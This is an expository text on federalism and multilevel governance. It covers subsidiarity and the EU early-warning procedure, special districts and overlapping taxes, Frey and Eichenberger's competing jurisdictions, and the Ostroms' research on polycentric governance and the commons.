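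Cai and Treisman (2004) argue in *State corroding federalism* that competition between regions can undermine the central government that is supposed to supervise it. A region can attract firms by shielding them from national tax collectors, bankruptcy courts or regulators. Their examples come from Russia, China and the United States.

### The people who stay

Freedom to leave is valuable in itself, especially to someone whose vote will never change the government. The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes this case in *Libertarianism and Federalism*, arguing that federalism protects liberty partly by letting people "vote with their feet". But many people cannot easily move, because they may be caring for a parent or working in an industry that exists in only a few places. Schragger (2019), in *Federalism, Metropolitanism, and the Problem of States*, questions the assumption that labor and capital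 are fully mobile and points out that the twenty largest American city-regions produce almost 52% of the country's output. Where jobs are this concentrated, a city can treat its residents quite badly before they leave.

Whether mobile people protect less mobile ones depends partly on whether the government has to treat them alike. In the earlier tax example, suppose half the tax base has a mobility of 1 and the other half a mobility of 2. If the government must charge everyone the same rate, it raises the most revenue at 33%. If it can charge them separately, it sets 25% for the more mobile half and 50% for the less mobile half. A single rate lets the less mobile half benefit from the other half's threat to leave, and a special tax deal for mobile companies removes that protection.

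Hirschman also warned that exit can weaken voice. The first people to leave a failing school or town are often those who care most about its quality and would have complained most effectively. He had noticed that Nigeria's railway stayed bad despite competition from trucks. Its most demanding customers switched to trucks, and public money covered the losses.

A provincial ruler can also have little to fear from people leaving. Juárez depended on national transfers, so he lost little revenue when people left and may have been glad to see his critics go. Departures would have worried him more if the province had relied on its own taxes.

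Leaving can also strengthen people's political voice, though usually in the place they move to. Black Southerners who moved to Chicago or Detroit could vote there. Northern politicians came to need their support, which gave Congress one more reason to act on behalf of those still in Mississippi.

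## Subsidiarity and who decides the proper level

Stopping pollution that crosses borders may require a higher authority, but that authority can also take over tasks that towns and provinces handle well. Under subsidiarity, the best-known rule for deciding which level should act, a task stays with the lower level of government unless that level cannot do it adequately and a higher level can do it better.

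Subsidiarity puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to move a power to a higher level. The philosopher Andreas Follesdal (2025), in *Subsidiarity*, calls it a "rebuttable presumption for the local". A national ministry that wants to take over the fire brigades, for example, has to show that towns can't run them well enough. In Da Silva and Weinstock's version, from *Subsidiarity as a Normative Political Concept*, the final say should normally go to whichever body is closest to the decision or to the people it affects.

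A constitution can list the powers of each level of government without presuming in favor of the lower one. It can also presume the opposite and give the center every power it doesn't mention. Subsidiarity matters most where both levels may act and someone has to choose between them.

### Leaving alone and helping

The most influential statement of the principle is Pope Pius XI's encyclical *Quadragesimo Anno* (1931), which calls it "an injustice" to give a larger association what smaller ones can do. Subsidiarity combines this negative duty not to displace smaller groups with a positive duty to "furnish help" to them. If a village school runs out of money, the ministry should support it without taking it over. The two duties can conflict, because a school that depends on the ministry's money may end up obeying the ministry.

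Pius thought that individualism had destroyed the associations that once stood between individuals and the state, leaving the state with all their work. He accepted that some tasks had outgrown small associations, but he believed the state would govern better if it gave the lesser tasks back. He was writing while Mussolini's government was organizing Italian workers and employers into official syndicates, and he reported fears that the state was "substituting itself for free activity".

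The idea is much older than the encyclical. Follesdal finds a version in the Confucian philosopher Mencius, who in the fourth century BC gave the first duty to care for people in need to the family, then to the community, and finally to the ruler, who had to keep granaries as a last resort. In the early seventeenth century, the German Calvinist Johannes Althusius described the state as a product of agreements among smaller communities, which it could coordinate only with their consent.

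The European Union adopted subsidiarity in the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 to reassure member states as its powers grew. The current version, Article 5(3) of the Treaty on European Union, applies where the Union lacks exclusive power. The Union may act only if the objectives of the proposed action "cannot be sufficiently achieved by the Member States", including their regions and towns, and if the Union can achieve them better because of the action's "scale or effects". An EU law on swings would probably fail this test because each country can make its own playgrounds safe, but a law protecting birds that migrate from Sweden to Spain would probably pass.

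### Five theories with different answers

People who accept the term "subsidiarity" can disagree about almost everything else to do with it. *The Principle of Subsidiarity as a Constitutional Principle* (Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli, 2015) compares five theories of subsidiarity.

| Theory | Why the lower level should usually decide | Can a lower unit veto central action? |
|---|---|---|
| Althusius | Communities should be free from interference | Yes |
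| American confederalists | Local government guards against tyranny | Yes, or a large majority of units must agree |
| Economic federalism | Services fit better when the people who benefit from them decide and pay | No, because a free-riding unit could block a shared benefit |
| Catholic teaching | People develop through families and voluntary groups | No, and the center may interpret the principle |
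| Liberal contract theory | People have an interest in controlling the institutions that shape their lives | It depends on the likely effects |

Under the first two theories, a rich province is entitled to refuse to help pay for a flood barrier that protects the whole coast. An economist would overrule the province, and Catholic teaching would support this if the refusal threatened the public good. A liberal would first ask how each arrangement affects the people who live there.

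The theories also differ on how far down the principle applies. Article 5(3) mentions regions and towns but mainly protects the member states. Catholic teaching and economic federalism can justify moving a power from a member state's government to a region, or leaving a decision to individuals.

In his later book, Follesdal separates versions of subsidiarity that protect local governments from interference from versions that promote the interests of persons. He finds the second kind more convincing, because the first has no "quality control" over how local authorities treat people. But he admits that the second kind gives weaker support to local government. If the point is to serve people, a center that serves them better has a good case for taking over, so the versions that are easier to defend do less to restrain the center.

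### The early-warning procedure

Since 2009, national parliaments have had a formal way to object that an EU proposal violates subsidiarity. The European Union's *Protocol on the Application of the Principles of Subsidiarity and Proportionality* (2016), usually called Protocol 2, gives them eight weeks after receiving a draft law to send a "reasoned opinion" against it. Each of the 27 member states has two votes, for a total of 54. Sweden's single-chamber parliament casts both of its country's votes, while Germany's Bundestag and Bundesrat have one each.

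| Procedure | Threshold | Votes needed | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow card, police and criminal justice | One quarter | 14 | Whoever proposed the law must review it, then keep, amend or withdraw it and give reasons |
| Yellow card, other subjects | One third | 18 | The same |
| Orange card, under the ordinary legislative procedure | A majority | 28 | The Commission must review the proposal, and if it keeps it, the EU's legislators must consider the objection |

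The Commission is the EU's executive and drafts most of its laws. After an orange card, either legislative body can end the proposal on grounds of subsidiarity. This takes 55% of the members (15 of 27) in the Council, where the national governments vote, or a majority of the votes cast in the European Parliament.

This adds less than it seems to, because an ordinary law already needs the support of at least 15 governments, so 13 can block it by withholding their votes, and the European Parliament can also reject it. Even under the strongest procedure, national parliaments cannot veto a law themselves.

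They have rarely come close to using it. The European Parliament's *Application of the Treaty provisions related to the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) counted three yellow cards and no orange ones by November 2025:

- In 2012, parliaments objected to a regulation on the right to strike when companies operate across borders. The Commission withdrew it, but denied that it had violated subsidiarity and said the proposal lacked political support.
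- In 2013, they objected to a European Public Prosecutor's Office, which would prosecute fraud against the EU budget. The Commission kept the proposal. The governments could not agree unanimously, so 20 of them went ahead without the others in 2017.
- In 2016, chambers from 11 countries objected to new rules on workers whom employers send temporarily to another member state. The Commission kept the proposal, and it became law in 2018.

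Only the first card was followed by a withdrawal, and the second card probably mattered less than the unanimity requirement. The European Parliament found little evidence that the Commission significantly changes its proposals in response to reasoned opinions.

National parliaments now send fewer reasoned opinions, which are formal objections that an EU proposal breaches subsidiarity. The European Commission's *Annual Report 2024 on the application of the principles of subsidiarity* (2025) shows a fall from 84 in 2013 to 14 in 2024, though there were few new proposals in 2024 because a new Commission was taking office. Sweden's parliament sent six of the 14. The most contested proposal, on common rules for calculating the taxable profits of large companies, drew six votes, a third of the number needed for a yellow card. Ireland's parliament feared that the proposal would shift profits to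 large countries. The Commission replied that every country would still set its own tax rate.

Short deadlines may be part of the problem. A conference of national parliaments has asked to extend the deadline from eight weeks to ten and to set the yellow-card threshold at one quarter for all subjects. Agence Europe's *Lowering 'yellow card' threshold for national parliaments would require treaty change* reports that the Commission opposes the lower threshold, which would require a treaty change.

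Parliaments that lose the political argument can turn to the EU's Court of Justice, usually through their governments. The European Parliament counted two court cases arising from the early-warning procedure, and the Court found no violation in either. In 2024 the EU's lower court also rejected a claim that the Commission had breached subsidiarity by taking over a competition case at a national authority's request. That year the French National Assembly became the first national chamber to bring a subsidiarity case. Its challenge to a law on asylum and migration was still pending in September 2025.

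### A polluted river and a mistreated minority

Suppose a province lets a tannery pollute a river that supplies drinking water to another province downstream. Most versions of subsidiarity let the central government act here. Canada's Supreme Court uses a similar test, which asks whether the provinces are unable to deal with a problem themselves. Pollution that crosses provincial borders is a typical example.

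"Unable" is an awkward word for this case, though, because the upstream province could easily close the tannery but doesn't want to. Read literally, the test would protect the polluter. A better test is whether the provinces, left to themselves, will protect everyone the river reaches.

The answer is less clear when governments disagree about what counts as harm. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli imagine a province that attracts businesses with low taxes and weak protection for workers. Its neighbors complain that they can no longer afford to help their poor. The low-tax province replies that redistribution was never one of its aims, so it has harmed nobody. Subsidiarity cannot settle that argument, because the two sides want different things from government.

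Central action can also make matters worse. A common environmental standard may be lower than the one a strict country such as Germany would have set alone. A minimum standard that lets each country set a stricter one avoids most of this problem.

Subsidiarity is harder to apply when a local majority mistreats a minority. If a town funds most of its schools generously but neglects the one a minority attends, most of its voters may still think it is doing an adequate job. The center may step in only if equal treatment is one of the objectives it is supposed to secure. Otherwise, subsidiarity doesn't help the minority and can even protect an authoritarian enclave.

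Supporters of South Africa's apartheid governments used a doctrine related to subsidiarity to defend the separate "homelands" for Black South Africans. The doctrine, Dutch Calvinist "sovereignty in one's social circle", has the same roots as Althusius's theory. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli reply that it was about voluntary groups, whereas the government created the homelands and imposed segregation by force. They also doubt that subsidiarity should decide where to draw the boundaries between units. Their defense of the doctrine is fair, but it means that subsidiarity needs another principle to determine which units deserve its protection.

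The usual remedy is to add individual rights that bind every level of government. Canada adopted a Charter of Rights and Freedoms in 1982, and all EU members are subject to the European Convention on Human Rights. These rights then protect the minority, and subsidiarity determines at most how the courts enforce them. Some people in Britain and elsewhere have used subsidiarity to argue against international judges overriding national laws. A court could partly accommodate them by asking a legislature to reconsider its law instead of striking it down, or by deferring more to countries with good records.

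### Who judges whether the lower level is adequate

The main objection to subsidiarity is that it doesn't say who decides whether a lower government is doing well enough. If a central authority decides, it will tend to find that its own action is needed. In the EU, for example, when enough national parliaments object that a draft law violates subsidiarity (a "yellow card"), the European Commission usually reviews its own proposal.

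The legal scholar Gareth Davies, whom Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli quote, takes the objection further by arguing that subsidiarity takes the Union's goals for granted and concerns only who should carry them out. If the goal is identical rules for selling bread across Europe, no country can achieve it alone, so the Union always passes the test without having to show that Europe needs identical rules. In Canada, the test of provincial inability seems to have justified more centralization, though one might have expected less.

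Letting the lower units judge doesn't work either, because the upstream province would always decide that its tannery needed no outside interference. The Catholic Church largely avoids this problem because its members accept a hierarchy that settles who decides, but a federation often has no judge that both levels trust in the same way. The EU's Court partly solves this by including a judge from each member state, but it is also an institution of the Union whose powers it polices.

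The vague phrase "sufficiently achieved" makes this worse. De Figueiredo and Weingast thought states need a shared line, and this phrase is a poor one because each of the 27 parliaments can read it differently. A list of powers is easier to police, although it goes out of date.

Defenders reply that the principle is useful even without a neutral judge, because it forces the center to argue its case in public. Protocol 2 requires the Commission to support its claims with evidence, including numbers where possible. Follesdal and Muñiz Fraticelli think such debates may teach politicians to consider the common good, though they concede that other rules could do this too. The European Parliament has warned against turning subsidiarity checks into a "box-ticking exercise", so having to give reasons is probably a weak restraint on its own.

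National parliaments also influence EU law through their governments, which vote in the Council, so the small number of yellow cards doesn't prove that nobody is restraining the Commission. But when a parliament stops a proposal this way, the restraint comes from its government's vote and would exist even without a principle of subsidiarity.

A more promising reply is that courts can review whether the central authority had adequate grounds for a rule without deciding the political question themselves. In October 2024 the Court of Justice annulled an EU rule that required trucks used in international transport to return to their home country every eight weeks. According to the European Commission, the Court held that the legislators had not shown they had enough information to assess the rule's proportionality, meaning whether it went further than necessary. The Court therefore did not need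 to decide whether the rule was proportionate.

Judges could treat subsidiarity the same way and strike down a law if lawmakers never seriously examined whether the member states could achieve its goal themselves. A determined center could still gather a lot of evidence for its law, but opponents would at least have something specific to challenge.

This would not fully answer Davies, because the evidence would still be about goals that someone else had chosen. Follesdal himself concludes that subsidiarity helps only when the ultimate objectives are given. Whoever sets them has much of the power that subsidiarity is supposed to share out. For example, a treaty whose goal is safe drinking water leaves towns far more room than one whose goal is uniform water rules.

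## General-purpose governments and single-task districts

The debate over subsidiarity is mostly about whether a task belongs to towns, provinces or the national government. A task can also go to a body of its own, such as a water board whose borders follow a river rather than provincial boundaries. *Unraveling the Central State, but How?* (Hooghe and Marks, 2003) treats these as the two basic ways of spreading authority out from a central state. Type I consists of general-purpose jurisdictions, which are governments that handle many tasks for everyone in one territory. Type II consists of task-specific jurisdictions, which are public bodies that each handle one task, with borders drawn for that task.

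New Mexico is a general-purpose jurisdiction, while the Middle Rio Grande Conservancy District, which manages the river through four of the state's counties, is a task-specific one. The district decides when farmers get water, maintains irrigation ditches and helps control floods (Wentworth, *Low turnout for Middle Rio Grande Conservancy District election is a threat*).

| Feature | New Mexico | The conservancy district |
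|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Bundled: schools, police, roads, courts and more | One field: the river's water |
| Members | Each resident belongs to one state and to one county inside it | A farmer also belongs to a county, a school district and other bodies with different borders |
| Levels | Few: state, county, town | No fixed number, because each district can be as large as its task requires |
| Design | Lasting, and much the same everywhere | Made for one problem, and easier to change or close |

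Hooghe and Marks report that about a third of the international organizations that existed in 1981, most of which had narrow tasks, were gone ten years later. American federal agencies took fifty years to lose a third of their number. But single-task bodies can also last. The Middle Rio Grande district, for example, dates from the 1920s.

The two types also rely on different restraints. General-purpose governments are usually based on a community that people feel they belong to, and they have parliaments and courts for settling conflicts, so people who dislike a decision mostly use voice. Many task-specific bodies are meant to be easy to join and leave, so people rely more on exit. Exit is easier from an international agency than from a water district, which a farmer can't leave without selling the farm.

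### Fewer negotiators or fewer negotiations

The main drawback of having many governing bodies is that those whose decisions affect one another have to reach agreements. Hooghe and Marks quote the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who held that the effort of negotiating rises exponentially with the number of parties. For example, suppose a deal needs everyone's consent, and each body has a 95% chance of accepting it, independently of the others. Three bodies will all accept it 86% of the time, ten bodies 60% of the time, and fifty bodies only 8% of the time.

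General-purpose jurisdictions limit the number of bodies that must agree. Each handles many tasks, so a country needs only a few levels, and these differ greatly in size. When Hooghe and Marks wrote, a typical American state had 3.76 million people, a typical county 69,600 and a typical town 8,800. Governments at the same level never share territory, so they have less to negotiate about. A single court system usually settles the remaining disputes.

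Task-specific jurisdictions can be extremely numerous, so the aim is to give different jurisdictions tasks that have little to do with each other. A library board and a sewer board seldom need each other's consent. This works less well when tasks interact. In the late 1970s, seven public bodies shared responsibility for transit around San Francisco Bay, and one of them, the Metropolitan Transportation Commission, reviewed budgets and coordinated long-term plans for the whole region. Donald Chisholm, who studied the system in detail, thought it worked well, partly through informal networks. Still, even within transit, the tasks were connected closely enough to need a coordinator.

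### Which type restrains abuse better

A water board commands no troops and runs no courts, so it is badly placed to seize national power or to stop a president from seizing it. A state government has more means to resist. California could sue over its National Guard, and its governor's objections were national news. A single-task body can be an effective check if it controls something the ruler needs. Brazil's electoral court, though a national body and not a local district, did more to defend the 2022 election result than most governors did.

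Splitting up tasks should also make it harder to oppress people inside a province. If independent boards had run the schools, hospitals and water supply in Santiago del Estero, Carlos Juárez would have had to take control of each board, though a well-organized party might have been able to do that.

Within its own field, however, a district can be very unfair. Hooghe and Marks note that some American boards let only property owners vote. In 1973 the Supreme Court upheld such a rule in a California water storage district, where landowners had votes in proportion to their land's value and tenants had none. One company held enough votes to choose most of the board. Even a single-task district with a million people can have the weakness Madison saw in small societies, because the only people paying attention may be those with a strong interest in the task.

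Task-specific bodies have the clearest advantage when activity in one jurisdiction harms people in another. A river district that covers both a tannery in one province and the towns downstream in the next gives the people who drink the water a say over the tannery, which neither province would do alone.

Corruption depends a good deal on who is watching, and the American evidence on that is discouraging.

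### Forty thousand districts and few voters

The United States calls most of its task-specific jurisdictions special districts. The latest full Census of Governments, for 2022, counted 39,555 of them, more than three times as many as in 1952 (Silva and Wintemute, 2026, *Government Organization Summary Report*). It also counted 12,546 independent school districts, so single-task bodies made up 57% of the country's 90,837 local governments. An annual count for 2025 found 40,199 special districts.

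Nobody collects national figures on turnout in single-task district elections. The political scientist Christopher Berry (2024) cites a study of Nassau County, New York, where turnout for water, sanitation, library and fire districts was often below 5%, compared with 44% for governor in the same precincts that year. The county's local elections took place on 24 different dates over eleven months.

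Turnout is higher in Oregon, which mails every registered voter a ballot and elects most of its school, water and fire boards on one day in May. Statewide turnout was 27.3% in 2023, according to the La Grande Observer's *Voter turnout low in Union County for May 2023 special district election* (2023). Two years later, turnout in Clackamas County, a large county, was 20.3%, according to the county's *Voter Turnout Settles at 20.3%* (2025).

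District elections are often uncontested. Wentworth describes a Middle Rio Grande election with four candidates for four seats. BizWest's *The elections that weren't* (2022) found that every water district in its part of Colorado had canceled at least one election in the period it examined. Critics complained that the districts did too little to tell people about upcoming elections or how to run in them.

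Low turnout is a problem because the people who do vote aren't typical, even if others stay home because they are satisfied with their water. Berry and Gersen (2010), in *The Timing of Elections*, call this "selective participation" and argue that it is especially strong in single-task elections, where it favors groups with one overriding interest. In California school district elections, members of teachers' unions were two to seven times as likely to vote as other registered voters. Teachers' pay also tends to be higher in districts that vote on a separate day from state and national elections. Part of this problem is easy to fix, because moving local elections to the same day as national ones roughly doubles turnout.

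### Several boards taxing the same houses

Low turnout can lead a single-task district to approve spending that costs more than it is worth. Suppose a library district has 10,000 households and only the 500 keenest library users vote. A new branch would cost every household $10 a year. It would be worth $120 a year to each of the 500 voters and nothing to anyone else. They would approve it, although it would cost $100,000 a year and be worth $60,000. Under a city council, they would have to compete with supporters of parks and police for one budget. When each service has its own board, nobody is responsible for the total tax bill. Economists call this a common-pool problem because the boards draw on the same taxpayers, much as fishing fleets draw on the same lake.

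Berry (2008), in *Piling On*, tested whether overlap raises taxes, using data on 2,910 American counties from around 2002. Berry measured overlap as the ratio of single-task governments with the power to tax to municipalities. He compared this ratio with the revenue per resident that all of a county's local governments raised themselves, adjusting for income, population, education, ethnic makeup and other differences.

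Going from one overlapping body per municipality to four went with an extra $137 to $402 per resident, depending on the statistical method. That is roughly 10% to 25% of what the median county raised. Berry then checked four other explanations:

| Other explanation | What Berry found |
|---|---|
| Districts build costly infrastructure | Day-to-day spending was higher too, and capital spending was not |
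| Districts provide extra services | Counties with more overlap did not offer more kinds of service |
| Districts get around legal limits on city taxes | The effect was no larger in states with strict limits |
| Districts suit local tastes, so people gladly pay more | Districts with the same borders as a city or county showed a similar effect |

When Berry counted only spending on services that nearly every county provides, the effect fell to between 5% and 15%.

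Counties that favor high spending might create more districts, rather than more districts causing high spending. To address this, Berry predicted each county's overlap in 2002 from state laws on forming local governments or from its overlap in 1972, and the effect remained. These checks help, but a county that favored high spending in 1972 may well have still favored it in 2002.

A later analysis published by LSE (2019) found that overlap raised local revenue by up to 10% but increased the number of public employees only slightly, so the extra money does not seem to go mainly into hiring.

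The fishing comparison may be too pessimistic about schools. Ruggieri (2025), in *Overlapping Jurisdictions and the Provision of Local Public Goods*, compared school districts where voters narrowly approved new spending with otherwise similar districts where voters narrowly rejected it. Approval raised house prices by about 6%, and spending by the cities and special districts that taxed the same houses then rose by about 4%. In a model of the whole country, an extra dollar of school spending helped the finances of overlapping governments in 55% of cases and hurt them in 12%, though usually by less than ten cents. For city spending, gains and losses were about equally common.

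This is consistent with Berry, since total taxes can rise even when each board's spending helps the others, but it makes it harder to say that the extra spending is wasteful. Berry also leaves open whether it is, because competition between towns may keep taxes too low, and overlap would then raise them toward the right level.

Berry's book *Imperfect Union* (2009) finds that counties with strong party organizations largely avoid the problem. A party that wants to win the whole county has a reason to care about the total tax bill. But a party strong enough to coordinate a dozen boards also controls them, so their separation protects residents much less.

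### Frey and Eichenberger's competing jurisdictions

Some economists think the remedy is more single-task government, with real competition. In *The New Democratic Federalism for Europe* (1999), Frey and Eichenberger proposed functional, overlapping and competing jurisdictions (FOCJ). Citizens or towns could found a jurisdiction for any task, and it would have elected managers, hold referendums and levy its own taxes.

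Most radically, two of these bodies could offer the same service in the same place. A city might have several school jurisdictions, each with its own tax rate, and every family would have to join one. Frey (2009), in *A New Concept of European Federalism*, compares this to countries where health insurance is compulsory but people choose the insurer. Families could then leave a bad provider without moving house, which removes the greatest weakness of competition between towns.

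Switzerland has about 5,000 single-task districts called special communes. The most important ones run schools, and citizens set their tax rates at a meeting. People can also choose whether to belong to the Protestant or Catholic church commune and pay its tax. Swiss towns have also formed thousands of associations for hospitals, sewage and garbage, but these cannot levy taxes and rarely let citizens vote directly.

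Frey answers several objections, with mixed success. One is that citizens would face too many elections. Frey suggests holding them all by mail on three or four dates a year, and argues that voting on one concrete issue is easier than voting on a whole party program. Oregon's system is fairly close to Frey's proposal, but most voters there still don't take part.

Another objection is that all these bodies would need coordinating. Frey replies that people would draw the bodies' borders to avoid spillovers and would create a new body to handle any serious spillovers that remained. He also distrusts coordination because politicians can use it to form a cartel against voters. His warning is fair, but each new body would also add a party to the negotiations.

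Critics also fear that rich people would form their own jurisdictions and stop paying for anyone else. Frey answers that people who can choose services without moving have less reason to live apart, and that higher governments could still redistribute income. American experience partly supports the critics. Ruggieri notes that new local governments there tend to form where incomes and house values are already similar.

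More basically, Berry's work suggests that districts stacked on the same land do not compete for residents, since anyone who moves away leaves all of them at once. If a bad school board drives people out, the library and fire districts lose revenue too, so the school board bears only part of the loss. Giving more bodies the power to tax could make this worse. The objection is strong against ordinary special districts but weaker against FOCJ that people can switch between without moving. Such switching is realistic for schools but less so for river management and water supply, because a valley has only one river and usually one set of water pipes.

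### Sorting four real bodies

| Body | Tasks | Membership | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canton of Zurich | Many | Each resident belongs to one canton | General-purpose |
| Bay Area Rapid Transit District | Passenger trains | Overlaps with counties and other transit bodies | Task-specific |
| Port Authority of New York and New Jersey | Airports, bridges, tunnels and ports | Crosses a state line | Task-specific, with a wide range of tasks |
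| European Union | Many | Differs from task to task | Neither |

A body with a limited purpose can still serve someone else's political ends, as the Port Authority did in 2013. The governors of New York and New Jersey appoint its board. That year, allies of New Jersey's governor, Chris Christie, closed access lanes to the George Washington Bridge and jammed the streets of Fort Lee for days. The town's mayor had declined to endorse Christie for reelection.

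The European Union has many tasks, like a general-purpose government, but countries such as Denmark take part in only some of them. Frey would go much further and, for example, let Turkey join at once for free trade but leave the movement of workers for later. This flexibility has a drawback for countries that join only in part. Norway, for example, applies the Schengen border rules but has no vote when the Union changes them.

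## Polycentric governance in the work of Vincent and Elinor Ostrom

Frey wanted to create new districts that would compete for members. Vincent and Elinor Ostrom, a married couple who taught at Indiana University, studied the jumble of local governments Americans already had and asked whether it worked as badly as it looked. They concluded that many independent authorities often do better than one. Elinor Ostrom shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, mainly for her work on how people jointly manage fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Admirers of the theory often add that having many centers of authority limits the abuse of power, but this is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

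### From science to city government

Aligica and Tarko (2012), in *Polycentricity*, trace the idea to *The Logic of Liberty* (1951) by Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi thought science succeeded because of how scientists organize themselves, not because they follow a fixed method. Each chooses a problem and adjusts their work to what others have found. They all want the truth, but nobody knows in advance what it is, so no director could assign the steps that lead to it. Under a single authority, scientists could discover only as much as the person in charge could think of. Polanyi made the same argument against central economic planning.

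His comparison fits local government only partly. Scientists share a goal, and a chemist with a wrong theory can't tax anyone.

In the 1960s most experts on American cities wanted fewer governments. A metropolitan area typically contained a large city, dozens of suburbs and many special districts, and nobody governed the whole area. Reformers called this "organized chaos". Vincent Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961), in *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas*, questioned the reformers' ideal of a single dominant center, which they called "Gargantua". Charles Tiebout, an economist, had modeled towns competing for residents.

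Their main argument was that each service has its own best size. A single metropolitan government would be too large for police patrol, because officers need to know a few streets well. A suburb is too small to run a crime laboratory, which needs enough cases to keep its specialists busy. But the suburb can buy tests from the county and switch to another supplier if the work is poor, which a neighborhood inside a big city cannot do.

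### When fragmented authority becomes polycentric

Suppose three neighboring towns each run a fire brigade. The towns are independent if each sets its own budget and sends out its crews without asking the county. Their services overlap if more than one brigade can respond to the same fire. They adjust to one another if, say, one town buys a ladder truck and the others spend their money on ambulances because they know they can borrow the truck. They have shared rules if they agree on who pays when a crew crosses the border and a court will enforce the agreement.

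Without mutual adjustment and shared rules, the three towns' fire services are merely fragmented. Each town may buy its own ladder truck, and a house on the border may burn down while they argue over who should respond. If a county fire chief can overrule all three towns, the arrangement is a hierarchy. For Vincent Ostrom and colleagues, whether formally independent governments really work as a system was a factual question in each case.

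Vincent Ostrom returned to the idea a decade later in *Polycentricity*. As Aligica and Tarko explain, he contrasted polycentric systems with ones in which a single body has the final monopoly on legitimate force. He also gave conditions under which a polycentric system can organize itself. People must be free to set up new bodies and leave existing ones, have reasons to enforce the general rules, and be able to change those rules in an orderly way.

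Aligica and Tarko compared science, markets, common law, democracy and city government to see what all of them require. They settled on three necessary conditions: the centers act on their different views instead of just voicing them, they make everyday decisions without direction from above, and they find the shared rules useful. Much else can vary, including whether the members write the rules themselves, as citizens do in a democracy, or accept rules written by outsiders.

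### Small and large police forces

In the early 1970s, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested reformers' expectation that merging police departments would give residents better service for less money. In Indianapolis, they compared small, independent suburban departments with the city force, which they studied in neighborhoods next to the suburbs and very similar to them. They asked residents what crimes they had suffered, how the police had responded and how they rated the service.

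The team did similar work in Chicago and the St. Louis area, and other researchers repeated it in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and Nashville, Tennessee. In the Chicago study, the small forces served two poor Black suburbs and had far less money than the city police. The team also analyzed a survey of residents in 109 cities with more than 10,000 people to check that the results were not limited to a few places.

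They found no case in which a large department did better across their range of measures than small departments serving similar neighborhoods. In a later study of 80 metropolitan areas, they found little of the feared duplication, because two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people. The most efficient departments in areas with many departments also produced more from the same resources than the most efficient departments in areas with few.

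Large police units had an advantage in radio communication and laboratory work, and areas with only a few providers of these services were more efficient. The evidence therefore favored combining small patrol forces with larger supporting organizations over relying on small or large departments alone.

Matching neighboring areas was a sensible design because it removed many differences in income and housing, though not all of them. Some people had presumably moved to a suburb because they liked how it was run, so they would have rated its police well. A small force next to a big city may also look efficient partly because the city's detectives handle the criminals who work in both places. Still, the reformers had predicted a clear advantage for large departments, and several studies failed to find one.

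### Lobster fishing in Maine

The Ostroms' best-known work concerns common-pool resources, which are hard to keep people out of and which have less left for others whenever someone takes from them. In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that users of such a resource will together ruin it unless someone outside imposes rules, because each gains by taking more. Elinor Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, replied that people often make their own rules when governments let them.

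Elinor Ostrom first hoped to find the particular rules that made such arrangements last, but the rules varied too much from place to place. Her team recorded 27 different rules just for deciding who may use a resource. She therefore looked for broader regularities and proposed eight "design principles" that were common in long-lived systems and mostly missing from failed ones. The Maine lobster fishery matches most of them.

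| Design principle | Maine lobster fishery |
|---|---|
| Clear limits on the resource and its users | A fisher must belong to a "harbor gang" and may set traps only in its territory |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits | Fishing practices differ from one part of the coast to another |
| Users help to make the rules | Since the 1990s, elected zone councils have set limits on traps and fishing times |
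| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Fishers watch one another's traps |
| Penalties that start low and rise | Someone ties a rope to a misplaced trap as a warning, and destroys the trap if it happens again |
| Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes | A weak point, as gangs often answer intruders by secretly destroying their gear |
| The government accepts users' right to make rules | The state long left it to the gangs to limit the number of fishers |
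| Several layers for a resource that is part of something larger | The state sets size limits and protects egg-bearing females along the whole coast |

Fishers who catch a lobster with eggs cut a V-shaped notch in it and put it back, and anyone who catches it later must also release it. This works only if fishers all along the coast do the same, so a state law makes sense. Where a particular boat may fish is a local question. The state and local levels have also supported each other. When lobster stocks were very low in the late 1920s and many fishers were breaking local rules, the state threatened to close the fishery. By the late 1930s compliance and stocks had both recovered, though Ostrom cautions that one may not have caused the other.

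By the 1990s the catch was growing, and the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water to police 6,800 lobster fishers and all its other fisheries.

Farmers on the Chhattis Mauja canal in Nepal contribute labor in proportion to the water they receive. They divide both the water and the maintenance into 177 shares among 44 branch canals. A branch with five shares receives 5/177 of the water, supplies 5/177 of the labor and casts five of the 177 votes.

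### Overuse in the laboratory

Field cases like these can't show which feature of an arrangement matters most, so Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, studied promises and punishments separately and then together. Their title comes from Thomas Hobbes, who thought covenants without the sword were only words.

In the basic game, eight people each received tokens every round and divided them between a safe market and a common pool. A token in the safe market paid 5 cents. A token in the pool paid 23 cents, minus a quarter of a cent for every token the whole group had put there.

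The group earned the most by putting 36 tokens in the pool. Each token then paid 14 cents, 9 cents more than in the safe market, for a total gain of $3.24. But if one player who has put in the average of 4.5 tokens adds another, that player gains about 7.6 cents, while the other seven together lose about 7.9 cents. If all the players care only about their own earnings, each ends up putting in 8 tokens, or 64 in all. A token in the pool then pays 7 cents, and the total gain falls to $1.28, about 40% of the maximum.

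Elinor Ostrom later summarized this research program's results. Players received either 10 or 25 tokens a round and could do much more damage with 25.

| What players could do | Tokens each | Share of the maximum gain | Share of decisions that broke the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but choose | 10 | 37% | no agreement |
| Nothing but choose | 25 | −3% | no agreement |
| Talk before every round | 10 | close to 100% | 5% |
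| Talk before every round | 25 | 62% | 13% |
| Pay to fine one another | 25 | 39%, but the fines and fees wiped out the gains | no agreement |
| Talk once, then fine one another | 25 | 85%, or 69% after fines and fees | not given |
| Agree on their own plan and fines | 25 | 93%, or about 90% after fines | 4% |

Talking helped a great deal, though standard game theory gave no reason to expect it to, because nobody could enforce a promise and players made their choices in private. Players who suspected someone of cheating scolded the unknown culprit, and that was often enough to stop the cheating. Fines without talk did little good, partly because some players used them to take revenge on people they suspected of having fined them.

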